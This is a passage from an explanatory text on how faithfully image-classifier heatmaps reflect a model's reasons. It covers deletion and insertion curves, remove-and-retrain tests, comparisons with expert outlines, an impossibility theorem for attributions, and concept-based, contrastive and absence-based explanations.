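Passing any of these tests is only weak evidence that a map marks the right region. Grad-CAM maps flipped left to right would change just as much as the originals when the weights were randomized, so they would pass even though they marked the wrong side of the picture.

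### Deletion and insertion curves

Flipped maps would do badly in a test that covers the marked pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the best-known version, which consists of deletion and insertion, along with RISE. Deletion starts with the full picture and removes pixels a few at a time, in order of importance, while recording the probability of the predicted label, which should fall quickly if the map is good. Insertion starts with a heavily blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly.

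The score is the area under the resulting curve. If $h_k$ is the probability after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}.$$

Low values are good for deletion and high values for insertion.

Suppose a close-up of the husky consists of four equal parts: the left eye, the right eye and two parts that don't matter. The probability of "husky" is 0.9 if the classifier has the evidence it needs and 0 otherwise. Map A ranks both eyes first. Map B ranks the left eye first and the right eye last. If either eye is enough, deletion with map A gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, and the area is (0.9 + 0.45 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.34. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

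| Classifier | Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye is enough | A | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Either eye is enough | B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Both eyes are needed | A | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Both eyes are needed | B | 0.11 | 0.11 |

When either eye is enough for the classifier, the maps score the same on insertion, because adding the first eye restores the label. When the classifier needs both eyes, the maps score the same on deletion, because removing the first eye changes the label. A map scores well on deletion if it ranks a necessary region early, and on insertion if it ranks a sufficient one early.

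Many researchers report a single number, the insertion area minus the deletion area, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does. In the example, that number is 0.45 for map A and zero for map B with both classifiers, although map B fails for a different reason with each classifier.

According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), insertion also tends to favour spread-out maps, which bring in more secondary evidence, while sharper maps tend to do better at deletion. This would help explain why RISE, whose maps are smooth, does especially well at insertion. With ResNet50 on ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues measured an insertion score of 0.727 for RISE and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The deletion scores were closer, at 0.108 and 0.123.

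The fill used in the test can also favour methods that make the same assumption. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for a linear classifier, where one would expect every reasonable method to agree. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its brightness. Adding random noise with an average of ½ changes the score, on average, by half the weight, whatever the brightness. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. With zeros, the effects are 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. With noise, they average 1.5 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion scores with zeros, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad get them with noise.

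Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and found that deletion rankings for ResNet50 changed considerably with the fill. Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from pictures unlike anything the network normally handles, so their stability may be weak evidence of how the network treats real photographs. Elisha and colleagues, by contrast, report that trends in their results stayed the same with black, blurred and noisy fills. They tested ten methods, mostly with new measures of their own, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But a researcher can't assume a ranking is stable without trying several fills.

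In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried several fills with a vision transformer that sorts breast scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. The last column of the table shows a method that needs no fill. It removes a patch from the computation by blocking it from the transformer's attention. Gradient attention rollout uses gradients for the chosen label to adjust the weights in attention rollout. All the numbers are deletion scores, and lower is better.

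| Ranking of patches | Black fill | Darkest value in the scan | White fill | Patch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, no method does much better than a random order. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and Poolpol and colleagues suspect that the foreign patches disrupted the network wherever they were placed. With blocked patches, the methods clearly beat chance. Which method ranks first also depends on small choices in the test. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tie over the full curve, but rollout is slightly ahead in the first 30%, which covers the patches a circle would be most likely to include. Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on insertion. These gaps are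 within the margin of error, and the classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the study is better evidence about the test than about which method to use.

A deletion score means little without the random row for comparison. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), heatmaps for DenseNet121, a convolutional network, scored 0.544 on about 200 images, against 0.508 for random pixels, so following the map was worse than removing pixels at random. Attention rollout for a small vision transformer scored 0.221 against 0.480, so it clearly found something that mattered to that network. The networks differ as well as the maps, so these scores don't show that rollout is the better method in general.

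Finally, Elisha and colleagues point out that both curves track only one label's probability. If a map marks features that all dogs share, removing them will lower the probability of "husky", and the map will score well even if those features don't explain why the classifier preferred "husky" to "malamute". They propose tracking the gap between the two labels' probabilities instead.

### Removing pixels and retraining

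When the probability falls during deletion, the network may have lost evidence, or the damaged picture may simply have confused it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by training a new network on the damaged pictures. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
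2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger drop means a better map.

In the first test, removing 90% of the pixels at random cut ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the label was still there, so the original network's drop in accuracy came largely from the unfamiliar input.

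Three kinds of heatmap (gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) did worse than random removal on three collections of pictures, at every fraction tested. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging over noisy copies with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the values before averaging, or using their variance, did far better than random removal. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting, and the results varied little, so luck in training is an unlikely explanation.

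Unlike deletion, however, ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the pictures, not which information the original network used. Suppose the original network relies only on the red sled, and a heatmap correctly marks the sled in every picture. A new network trained on the pictures without the sleds can learn to recognize huskies by their faces, so accuracy hardly drops and the heatmap gets a bad score even though it is faithful.

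Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may hold up until every redundant cue is gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as more pixels are removed. In an artificial task with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, they ranked the useless inputs first. Without retraining, this worst possible ranking seemed to work because removing useless inputs still disturbed the model. With retraining, accuracy correctly held until three quarters of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to disappear. The method works well in this task because the researchers knew how many inputs mattered. A photograph has thousands of overlapping cues, so a drop is harder to interpret.

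The redundancy of neighbouring pixels may also explain why only two methods succeeded. Those two tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed scattered pixels. A new network can often predict a missing pixel from the ones next to it, but not when the whole object is gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns that ROAR results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the model or the explanation. It recommends reporting, alongside the score, how much a map's values vary between neighbouring pixels. The pattern of gaps may also reveal the label, as in Carter and colleagues' experiment with remnants.

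### Comparing the region with an expert's outline

The most intuitive test is whether the heatmap highlights the object. In the pointing game, a heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest point falls inside the area a person has marked. With ResNet50 on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues report hit rates of 88.9% for RISE and 90.6% for class activation mapping. On MSCOCO, another collection, the rates were only 55.6% and 58.4%. Because only one point counts, a heatmap can be a hit when its peak is on the dog's nose but most of its importance is on the sled. Comparing the whole highlighted region with the person's outline is stricter, but the result then depends on the threshold used to define the region.

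*Benchmarking Saliency Methods for Chest X-ray Interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known medical comparison of this kind. The researchers tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on three types of convolutional network. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and lung lesions. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists in overlap and in the share of hits. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

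The method probably causes some of this gap. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so its regions can't follow a thin or irregular finding even if the classifier relies on that finding. But the classifier may also have used something else. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM matched the outlines better when the classifier was more confident, which would make sense if the classifier had sometimes failed to find the abnormality and the map accurately reflected this. The correlation doesn't prove it, since obvious findings may be easier both for the classifier to detect and for Grad-CAM to locate.

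A further test is to cover the outlined area and run the classifier again. If the score drops sharply and the heatmap was bright somewhere else, the map missed evidence that the classifier needed. If the score doesn't move, the classifier could do without the finding in that image, and a map that ignores it may be right. Another cue may have been enough to keep the score up, so it also helps to show the classifier the finding alone. In Akter and colleagues' study, the heatmap peak rarely fell inside pituitary tumours, and this kind of test would help to decide between the two explanations they had to leave open.

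A region can overlap the object well without reflecting the model. In Choe and colleagues' localization test, even a blurred spot in the centre of every picture scored well.

### An impossibility theorem

All the tests so far judge methods by experiment. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what certain heatmaps can reveal. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in score from the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the value it would get if its function were the entire classifier. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

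Suppose someone wants to know how the score responds when one pixel changes by up to $\delta$, and has two possibilities in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls". They use some rule to choose between these based only on the heatmap. Let specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all classifiers that show the first behaviour, and sensitivity its lowest probability among those that show the second. The theorem states that

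$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The theorem requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the range of small changes, which is normally true of a black image. It also requires the family of possible classifiers to be rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way near the actual picture and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear classifiers don't, and integrated gradients gives the right answer for them.

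A case with one pixel shows why the theorem holds. The pixel's brightness is 0.5, the baseline is 0, and the question is what happens between 0.4 and 0.6. Two classifiers give these scores, with straight lines in between:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of classifier A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Score of classifier B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's, but a complete method must give the pixel a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both cases. Since the rule receives the same number for both models, it outputs "rises" with the same probability $p$ for each. It is therefore right about A with probability $p$ and about B with probability $1-p$, and these add up to 1. The same argument works with more pixels if their contributions are added to the score as separate terms, because linearity keeps this pixel's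 value at 0.8.

The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it is reliable for sufficiently small changes, though not for larger ones. The problem with complete methods is that their values also depend on how the classifier behaves between this picture and the baseline, which is irrelevant to small changes to the picture.

The theorem is about what one can infer from the values of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients does. Sarpong and Commey summarize it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which isn't quite accurate. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or RISE, which aren't complete in general, but it doesn't show that those methods are any better.

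Since the guarantee has to hold for every possible classifier, networks trained on real data might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, three of them image datasets. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether heatmaps predicted the direction of the effect, or whether it was unusually large. On the images, integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance, and so did gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. Single pixels are a hard case because each has so little influence. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment doesn't show how well a heatmap would predict the effect of changing the husky's whole head.

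Bilodeau and colleagues' own answer is to ask a narrow question and test the classifier directly. To find out whether a pixel matters at all within a given range, one can try random values and see whether the score moves. Suppose the score can change by at most $L$ times the change in brightness, and only effects of size $\varepsilon$ or more are of interest. Then, according to their theorem, $n$ trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with a probability of at least

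$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a probability of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of trials needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary independently. For ten pixels, such as part of a watermark, it is estimated at about 20,000.

A question about a circled region can take much less computation to answer. Running the classifier once more shows whether it still predicts "husky" when a particular grey patch covers the animal's head. The answer doesn't depend on a heatmap and is exact for that patch and photograph, but it may not hold for a different fill.

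### Whether the tests agree

The tests often rank the same methods differently, so whether guided backpropagation looks good or bad can depend on the test. It failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization test, while plain gradients passed. When Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred content and compared the effects with the heatmaps, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, guided backpropagation, plain gradients and integrated gradients all did worse than random.

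Grad-CAM has a better record. It passed the randomization test, came closest to the radiologists' outlines and was one of the two best methods for breast scans. HiResCAM did better than Grad-CAM in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' dead-zone experiment, but worse on the breast scans with every fill. Both results may be correct, since the networks were different, but they mean that a method's success on one network is weak evidence for its faithfulness on another.

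Some disagreement is expected because the tests measure different things: dependence on the weights, the effect of covering pixels, the information left in the data and agreement with people. Conflicting rankings from a single test after a change of fill, which Picard and colleagues found with deletion, are more worrying. Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Because these rankings are averages over many pictures, even a method that ranked first on every test could still put the circle in the wrong place on the photograph of the husky.

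## What a region cannot say about the model's reasons

A correctly placed circle still leaves much of a prediction unexplained. Suppose covering the husky's head changes the label from "husky" to something else, and the head alone is enough to produce the label "husky". The classifier could be responding to the pale eyes, pointed ears, facial markings or fur texture, all of which are inside the circle. The circle also doesn't show whether another part of the photograph would have been enough, why the label was "husky" and not "malamute", or whether the prediction depended on something missing from the picture.

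### Where but not what

A circle around a bird's wing has the same problem, because the wing's colour, pattern and shape all occupy the same pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, ran the Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. They used LIME to pick out the segments that supported each label. The segments for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which they took as the reason for the mistake. They thought this should increase trust in the network, because the mistake was reasonable. But acoustic guitars have fretboards too, so something about this one must have favoured the wrong label, perhaps its colour or its narrow shape. The highlighted segments don't show what it was.

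*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The heatmaps look almost the same. Rudin concludes that a heatmap shows which part of a picture a network uses but not how the network uses it, and objects to the practice of publishing only the map for the correct label. A reader who sees only the husky map cannot know that the flute map looks equally convincing.

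Maps for different labels may look alike partly because of the methods used to make them. Rudin notes that such maps tend to highlight edges, which are the same for every label. Some methods separate labels better. Class activation mapping, for example, marked different parts of a building for "dome" and "palace". But two labels can also depend on the same pixels. If the husky's face raises the score for "husky" and lowers the score for "poodle", two faithful maps will both mark the face. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends replacing such explanations with models simple enough for people to read directly.

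When people explain a picture to each other, they usually say what matters about each part they point to. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) interviewed experts by video about bird photographs and X-rays for *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*. One birdwatcher identified a Bell's vireo, a small grey songbird, by circling parts of it and commenting on each. The legs and bill were thicker than a warbler's, the ring around the eye was broken, and the wing bars were weak. The birdwatcher also named the species most easily confused with it, the gray vireo, and described how it would differ. A radiologist outlined nodules in a chest X-ray and explained that they were dense, numerous and of varying size, which suggested cancer that had spread. In several years of reading medical journals and bird guides, Pazzani and colleagues had found heatmaps used to explain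 pictures only in articles about deep learning.

Twenty-one expert birdwatchers then rated annotated photographs on a scale from 1 to 7. Labelled arrows, like those in a field guide, got a median rating of 7 for emphasizing the right areas and 6.5 for usefulness in identifying the bird. Grad-CAM heatmaps got 3 and 2. The low rating for emphasis suggests that the heatmaps often marked areas that birdwatchers consider unimportant, so the arrows may have been rated higher for their placement as well as their labels. The heatmaps may still have correctly shown which areas the network used, since it needn't use the same features as a birdwatcher.

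In a second experiment, 336 students without expertise in birds learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as the Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess they saw the correct answer, either alone, with labelled arrows or with a heatmap. The researchers drew the heatmaps by hand over the same features that the arrows pointed to, to give heatmaps the best possible chance. A student finished a pair after getting 9 out of 10 consecutive photographs right. Labelled arrows significantly reduced the number of photographs students needed for every pair, but heatmaps made no significant difference compared with seeing only the answer. Showing students the right place apparently didn't help much without a few words on what to look for there. However, the experiment measured how well people learn about birds, not how well they understand a classifier.

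Wordless heatmaps can teach people something if there are several of them. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) describes XNN, a method that condenses a network's internal activity into a few features and draws a separate heatmap for each. With these maps, people's accuracy at telling five similar kinds of gull apart rose from 56% to 72%. The maps didn't help with four types of breast cancer cell, which people quickly learned to classify almost as well as the network.

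Pazzani and colleagues propose that a good explanation should be indistinguishable from an expert's. This standard is sensible for teaching people about birds but poor for checking a classifier, because a system could meet it by describing the bird correctly, regardless of what the classifier used to make its prediction.

### Concepts, sketches and text

Some methods try to identify which concepts a network uses. The best known, TCAV, needs example pictures for each concept, such as "striped". It finds the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the concept and measures how much the class score changes along that direction. This shows whether stripes matter to the "zebra" score but not where the stripes are in a given picture. TCAV can test only concepts that someone thought of in advance.

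Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, looked for a method that would find concepts by itself and also locate them. CRAFT collects pictures to which the classifier gave a particular label, including wrongly labelled ones, and cuts them into crops. It records the network's activations for each crop in a table $A$, with one row per crop, and approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

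$$A \approx U W^{\mathsf T}.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if a layer has only three activation values and the method finds the concepts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first concept and one of the second. To estimate a concept's importance, CRAFT varies the amounts and measures how much of the resulting variation in the output is due to that concept. It then makes a separate heatmap for each concept.

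In the paper's main example, ResNet50 labels an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap doesn't show why. CRAFT identified two concepts that most influenced the prediction. Fel and colleagues call them "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. The training images probably didn't include an astronaut's trousers. A circle around the astronaut's legs would have been correct, but few viewers would have guessed the connection with snow.

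People name each concept by looking at the crops with the highest amounts of it and deciding what they have in common. A concept named "ski pants" might really be "thick, wrinkled fabric". The crops for one concept can also show different things. When Li's group applied XNN to downy woodpeckers, one feature marked the red spot on the males' heads and a different area on the females, which have no red spot. Either cue was enough for the label, so the method could combine them into one feature and still reproduce the network's predictions perfectly.

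In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) criticize TCAV and similar methods for relying on correlations between concepts and predictions. Their method starts from the features that feed the classifier's last layer. It multiplies each feature's activation by its weight for the predicted label, then adds up these contributions, largest first, until the predicted label has the highest score. One feature was typically enough for ResNet-50, and three for a vision transformer. VisionLogic then blurs parts of the picture until it finds an area where blurring switches the feature off. This links the feature to that area by experiment, although the blur itself, rather than the loss of what the area showed, may sometimes switch the feature off.

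Even then, the name can be wrong. One ResNet-50 feature responded to foxes' ears and also to the tops of churches. Geng and colleagues suggest that the two share a triangular shape. Someone who had seen only the fox pictures would have called the feature "fox ears" and had no reason to doubt it.

It is unclear how much concepts help people predict what a classifier will do. Fel and colleagues report that CRAFT helped in two of three scenarios, but CRAFT was no better than no explanation in Geng and colleagues' experiment with 465 participants. VisionLogic was clearly better than no explanation in one of three scenarios, where people's accuracy was 25% higher.

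*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a line drawing. To explain a facial expression, its network first predicts concepts such as a raised eyebrow or a dropped jaw, then computes the label from them. The software uses heatmaps for the concepts to place pen strokes, then adjusts the strokes over 1,000 rounds so that the drawing matches both the photograph and the predicted label, as measured by CLIP.

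Zhang and colleagues showed 176 people such drawings, and several alternatives, for a fraction of a second and asked which of six expressions each one conveyed. Heatmaps did worst. At the shortest duration, 33 milliseconds, the drawings did better than even the original photographs. The comparison put heatmaps at a disadvantage because they appeared as coloured blobs without the photograph underneath. A version that kept the important parts of the photograph visible did better than the heatmaps.

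Zhang and colleagues describe the drawings as rationalizations that don't reveal the network's mechanism. Because the software adjusts each drawing to match the predicted label, a face labelled "surprised" will tend to look surprised in the drawing, whatever the network relied on. The drawing is therefore quick to understand, but it is weak evidence of how the network made its prediction.

Text could name the property, but if a separate model writes it, it may not reflect the classifier's reasons either. *Why Does It Look There?* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that when an auxiliary model such as GPT or CLIP describes another model's behaviour, its mistakes and inventions become part of the explanation. A caption under the husky might read "pale eyes" because the captioning model associates huskies with pale eyes, even if the classifier ignored them. A claim this specific can at least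 be tested by recolouring only the eyes and running the classifier again.

### One region among several

A single circle suggests that the prediction had a single basis. Shitole, Li and colleagues tested how often this is true in *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020). They divided ImageNet photographs into 49 square patches and searched for small groups of patches that gave a convolutional network at least 90% of its original confidence, where removing any patch would lower confidence below that threshold. In one photograph of a goldfinch, three different regions each met this standard. Two popular kinds of heatmap for the same photograph did not show these alternatives.

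A single region is often adequate, but for a substantial minority of pictures it leaves out an alternative that would have worked as well. About 80% of the photographs had at least one sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, which is a fifth of the picture. When regions could not overlap, the widest search found only one such region in 79% of photographs and two or more in about 18%. When they could share one patch, it found only one in 59% and two to five in 31%. Shitole and colleagues also report averages of about two and five regions per photograph, which are hard to reconcile with these percentages. Li, summarizing the work later, says that about 30% of images have more than one explanation.

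To show the alternatives together, Shitole and colleagues draw a structured attention graph. The top row has up to three sufficient regions that overlap as little as possible. Below each region, they show copies with one patch removed and the classifier's confidence in each copy, and they keep removing patches until the confidence falls below 40%. The graph works like a logical formula, with "and" between the patches in a region and "or" between regions. If either of the husky's eyes is enough for the label, the graph starts with two regions, one for each eye. If the classifier needs both eyes, the graph starts with one region containing both, and the confidence drops sharply when either is removed. LIME and RISE gave the eyes the same importance in both cases. The formula assumes that uncovering more of the picture never loses the label, which isn't true of every classifier.

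Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on 60 engineering students in three groups. Each student saw ten pairs of partly covered photographs and predicted which photograph in each pair the classifier would give the original label with more confidence. Students with graphs got 8.6 right on average. Those with heatmaps got 5.4 or 5.3, depending on the heatmap method, and guessing would give 5. Only the students with graphs were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

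The questions suited the graphs, because a graph shows partly covered photographs with their scores. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. Another 40 students, who used versions without the highlighting or with only the top row of the graph, scored significantly lower. According to Li, the graphs took about 70% more time than heatmaps. An earlier version without the highlighting took even longer and didn't improve accuracy, so a fuller explanation is evidently of little use if people can't find their way around it.

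Different networks can also rely on different regions of the same picture. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs, changing only the random starting weights. Birdwatchers use two field marks to tell one of the species from similar ones. Each network's Grad-CAM map highlighted only one of these marks, and the mark was different for each network. The researchers attribute this to how networks learn: a network that has learned one sufficient way to separate the classes doesn't need to learn the others.

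A user who wants to identify birds should hear about both field marks, but adding the second mark would make the explanation false as an account of either network. A circle measured on one network can't serve as a list of what distinguishes the species, and someone who learns from it may fail to recognize a bird when the circled mark is out of view.

### Why this label and not that one

The Bell's vireo expert spent much of the explanation on birds it could have been but wasn't. An ordinary heatmap for "husky" makes no such comparison. In the following invented example, a classifier gives "husky" a raw score of 5.0 and "malamute" 4.0, and a method divides each score among three parts of the photograph:

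| Part of the photograph | "Husky" | "Malamute" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and muzzle | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Eyes | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Sled | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The heatmap for "husky" is brightest on the fur and muzzle, which contribute almost as much to "malamute". The last column is a contrastive map, and it shows that the eyes decided between the two labels. With class activation mapping, the contrastive map needs no new calculation beyond subtracting one label's weights from the other's:

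$$\text{score}_{\text{husky}} - \text{score}_{\text{malamute}} = \sum_{i,j}\sum_k \big(w_k^{\text{husky}} - w_k^{\text{malamute}}\big)A^k_{ij}.$$

Subtraction also works for integrated gradients. It isn't reliable for finished Grad-CAM maps, which have already lost their negative values.

The right comparison depends on what the viewer wants to know. Pazzani and colleagues trained a network to predict both a bird's family and its species. For one photograph, the LIME map for "hawk" covered the beak and eye, while the map for "red-shouldered hawk" also covered the wing. A beginner might want the first map, while someone who can already recognize a hawk would want the second.

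The viewer may not know which alternative to ask about. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations*, therefore look for places where the network's evidence is ambiguous, and report each together with the two labels it might support. They had found that ordinary heatmaps for birds often cover much of the animal and hardly change between the most likely species. Their method computes a map for every label, plus one for how difficult the prediction is, which can be as simple as one minus the highest probability. At each place $(i,j)$ it multiplies the values for two labels $a$ and $b$ by the value for difficulty:

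$$m^{(a,b)}_{ij} = m^a_{ij}\; m^b_{ij}\; m^{\text{difficulty}}_{ij}.$$

If these values are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 on a bird's tail, the product is 0.28. If they are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on its bill, the product is 0.045, because the bill clearly favours one label. The method marks the places where the product exceeds a threshold.

In a photo of a bird that the network labelled "pelagic cormorant", one marked region could have belonged to either a common raven or a white-necked raven, which both have black legs and a solid black, fan-shaped tail. Neither raven was the predicted label, so a heatmap for the prediction would not have shown this ambiguity. Wang and Vasconcelos suggest that a doctor could use a list of such alternatives to choose the network's second suggestion over its first. They tested the regions by comparing them with bird parts that look similar in both species according to human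 annotations. Good agreement makes the regions plausible, but the test doesn't show that changing the tail would have made the network more certain.

Li and colleagues study how a network learns to separate labels. They sort its internal features into 32 recurring patterns, compute heatmaps at intervals during training, and check which patterns gain importance when confidence moves from one label to another. In a network learning handwritten digits, a diagonal stroke in the lower centre and a horizontal stroke in the upper centre, both of which 6 lacks, gained importance as confidence moved from 6 to 7. Another pattern favoured 7 at some stages and 2 at others. The method finds patterns whose importance changes along with confidence, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. Using it to choose which training pictures to alter reduced confusion between the digits the network mixed up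 most, but only by about five pictures.

A contrastive map still only marks a place, so if it marks the eyes, it does not show whether their colour or their shape mattered. A counterfactual image gives more information because it shows an altered picture that would receive the other label. One common way to make one is to replace parts of the husky photograph with parts from malamute photographs until the label changes. If replacing the eyes is enough, a person can compare the two pictures and see that the eyes went from blue to brown. But the shape of the eyes will have changed too, so another edit that alters only the colour is needed to determine which property mattered.

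### Evidence from what is missing

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that depend on something absent from the picture. A part of a network encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the picture lowers that part's activation. This requires only a negative connection from whatever detects the concept and some other source of positive activation.

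They trained a tiny network to sort images into those with a green pixel and those without. All the images also contained roughly ten pixels of other colours, which gave no clue to the answer. With simplified numbers, the network's score for "no green" works like this:

$$\text{score} = 0.1 \times (\text{number of other coloured pixels}) - 5 \times (\text{number of green pixels}).$$

An image with ten red and blue pixels and no green one gets a score of 1.0. Integrated gradients divides this score evenly, giving 0.1 to each red or blue pixel. The values add up to the score, and covering one of these pixels lowers it by 0.1, so the map is faithful in both respects. But images with a green pixel contain just as many red and blue ones. The image got its label because it has no green pixel, which a circled region cannot show.

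Hesse and colleagues reveal the reason by computing the map for "no green" on an image that does have a green pixel. The score is now 1.0 − 5 = −4.0, and the green pixel gets a value of −5. They call this non-target attribution, because it explains a label using images of other classes. The map must keep its negative values, which rules out finished Grad-CAM maps and any map that shows only magnitudes. A second technique searches for the patches that lower an activation most, which suggests which absent concepts to investigate. Counterfactual swaps were less helpful in the same test, because they identified the green pixel as the important difference but didn't show whether the network was responding to its presence or its absence.

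Covering parts of a picture also can't reveal that a model relied on the absence of something, since there is nothing to cover, but adding something can. Hesse and colleagues tested this on channels near the end of several ImageNet networks. For each channel, they took the 100 pictures with the strongest response and pasted a small patch into a random corner. In VGG19, a random patch reduced the average response from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch of the kind the channel responded to least reduced it to 0.94. The effect was much smaller in a vision transformer.

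Features of one dog breed suppressed some channels that were important for a similar breed. A channel for border collies, for example, responded less when it received patches from Leonbergers. Hesse and colleagues conclude that networks often recognize a breed partly by the absence of features from similar breeds. They measured internal channels, not final labels, so their results don't show how many predictions would change without this kind of evidence. But if the husky classifier works this way, it predicts "husky" partly because the dog has no malamute features, and no mark on the photograph can show that.

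Overlooking an absence can also spoil an attempt to repair a classifier. Hesse and colleagues trained networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using photographs in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch next to it and no malignant one did. Some networks received an extra penalty during training if their heatmaps for "benign" gave importance to the patch. Others received the same penalty for "malignant" as well, when the picture showed a benign lesion with a patch. The table gives accuracy on new photographs, averaged over the two classes:

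| Training | Patches on benign lesions | No patches | Patches on malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99% | 51% | 2% |
| Penalty for "benign" only | 92% | 77% | 41% |
| Penalty for both labels | 89% | 81% | 59% |

With the first penalty alone, the network largely stopped treating a patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it still treated the lack of a patch as a sign of a malignant one. It recognized only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch next to them. Penalizing both labels raised this to 43%. Accuracy on photographs without patches then matched that of a network trained without any patches. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias is gone, but the 43% recognition rate suggests that some of it remained. The additional maps also roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

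### Relations, counts and the picture as a whole

Other evidence is visible in the picture but doesn't belong to any one part of it. In their skin-lesion study, Zhang and colleagues use signs of melanoma including asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour and a diameter above 6 millimetres. They measure asymmetry by reflecting the lesion across its axis and calculating the share that doesn't match. They measure border irregularity as $P^2/(4\pi A)$, where $P$ is the perimeter and $A$ is the area. This value is 1 for a circle and about 1.27 for a square. All these signs are properties of the whole lesion, so a circle around it would look the same whichever sign the classifier had used.

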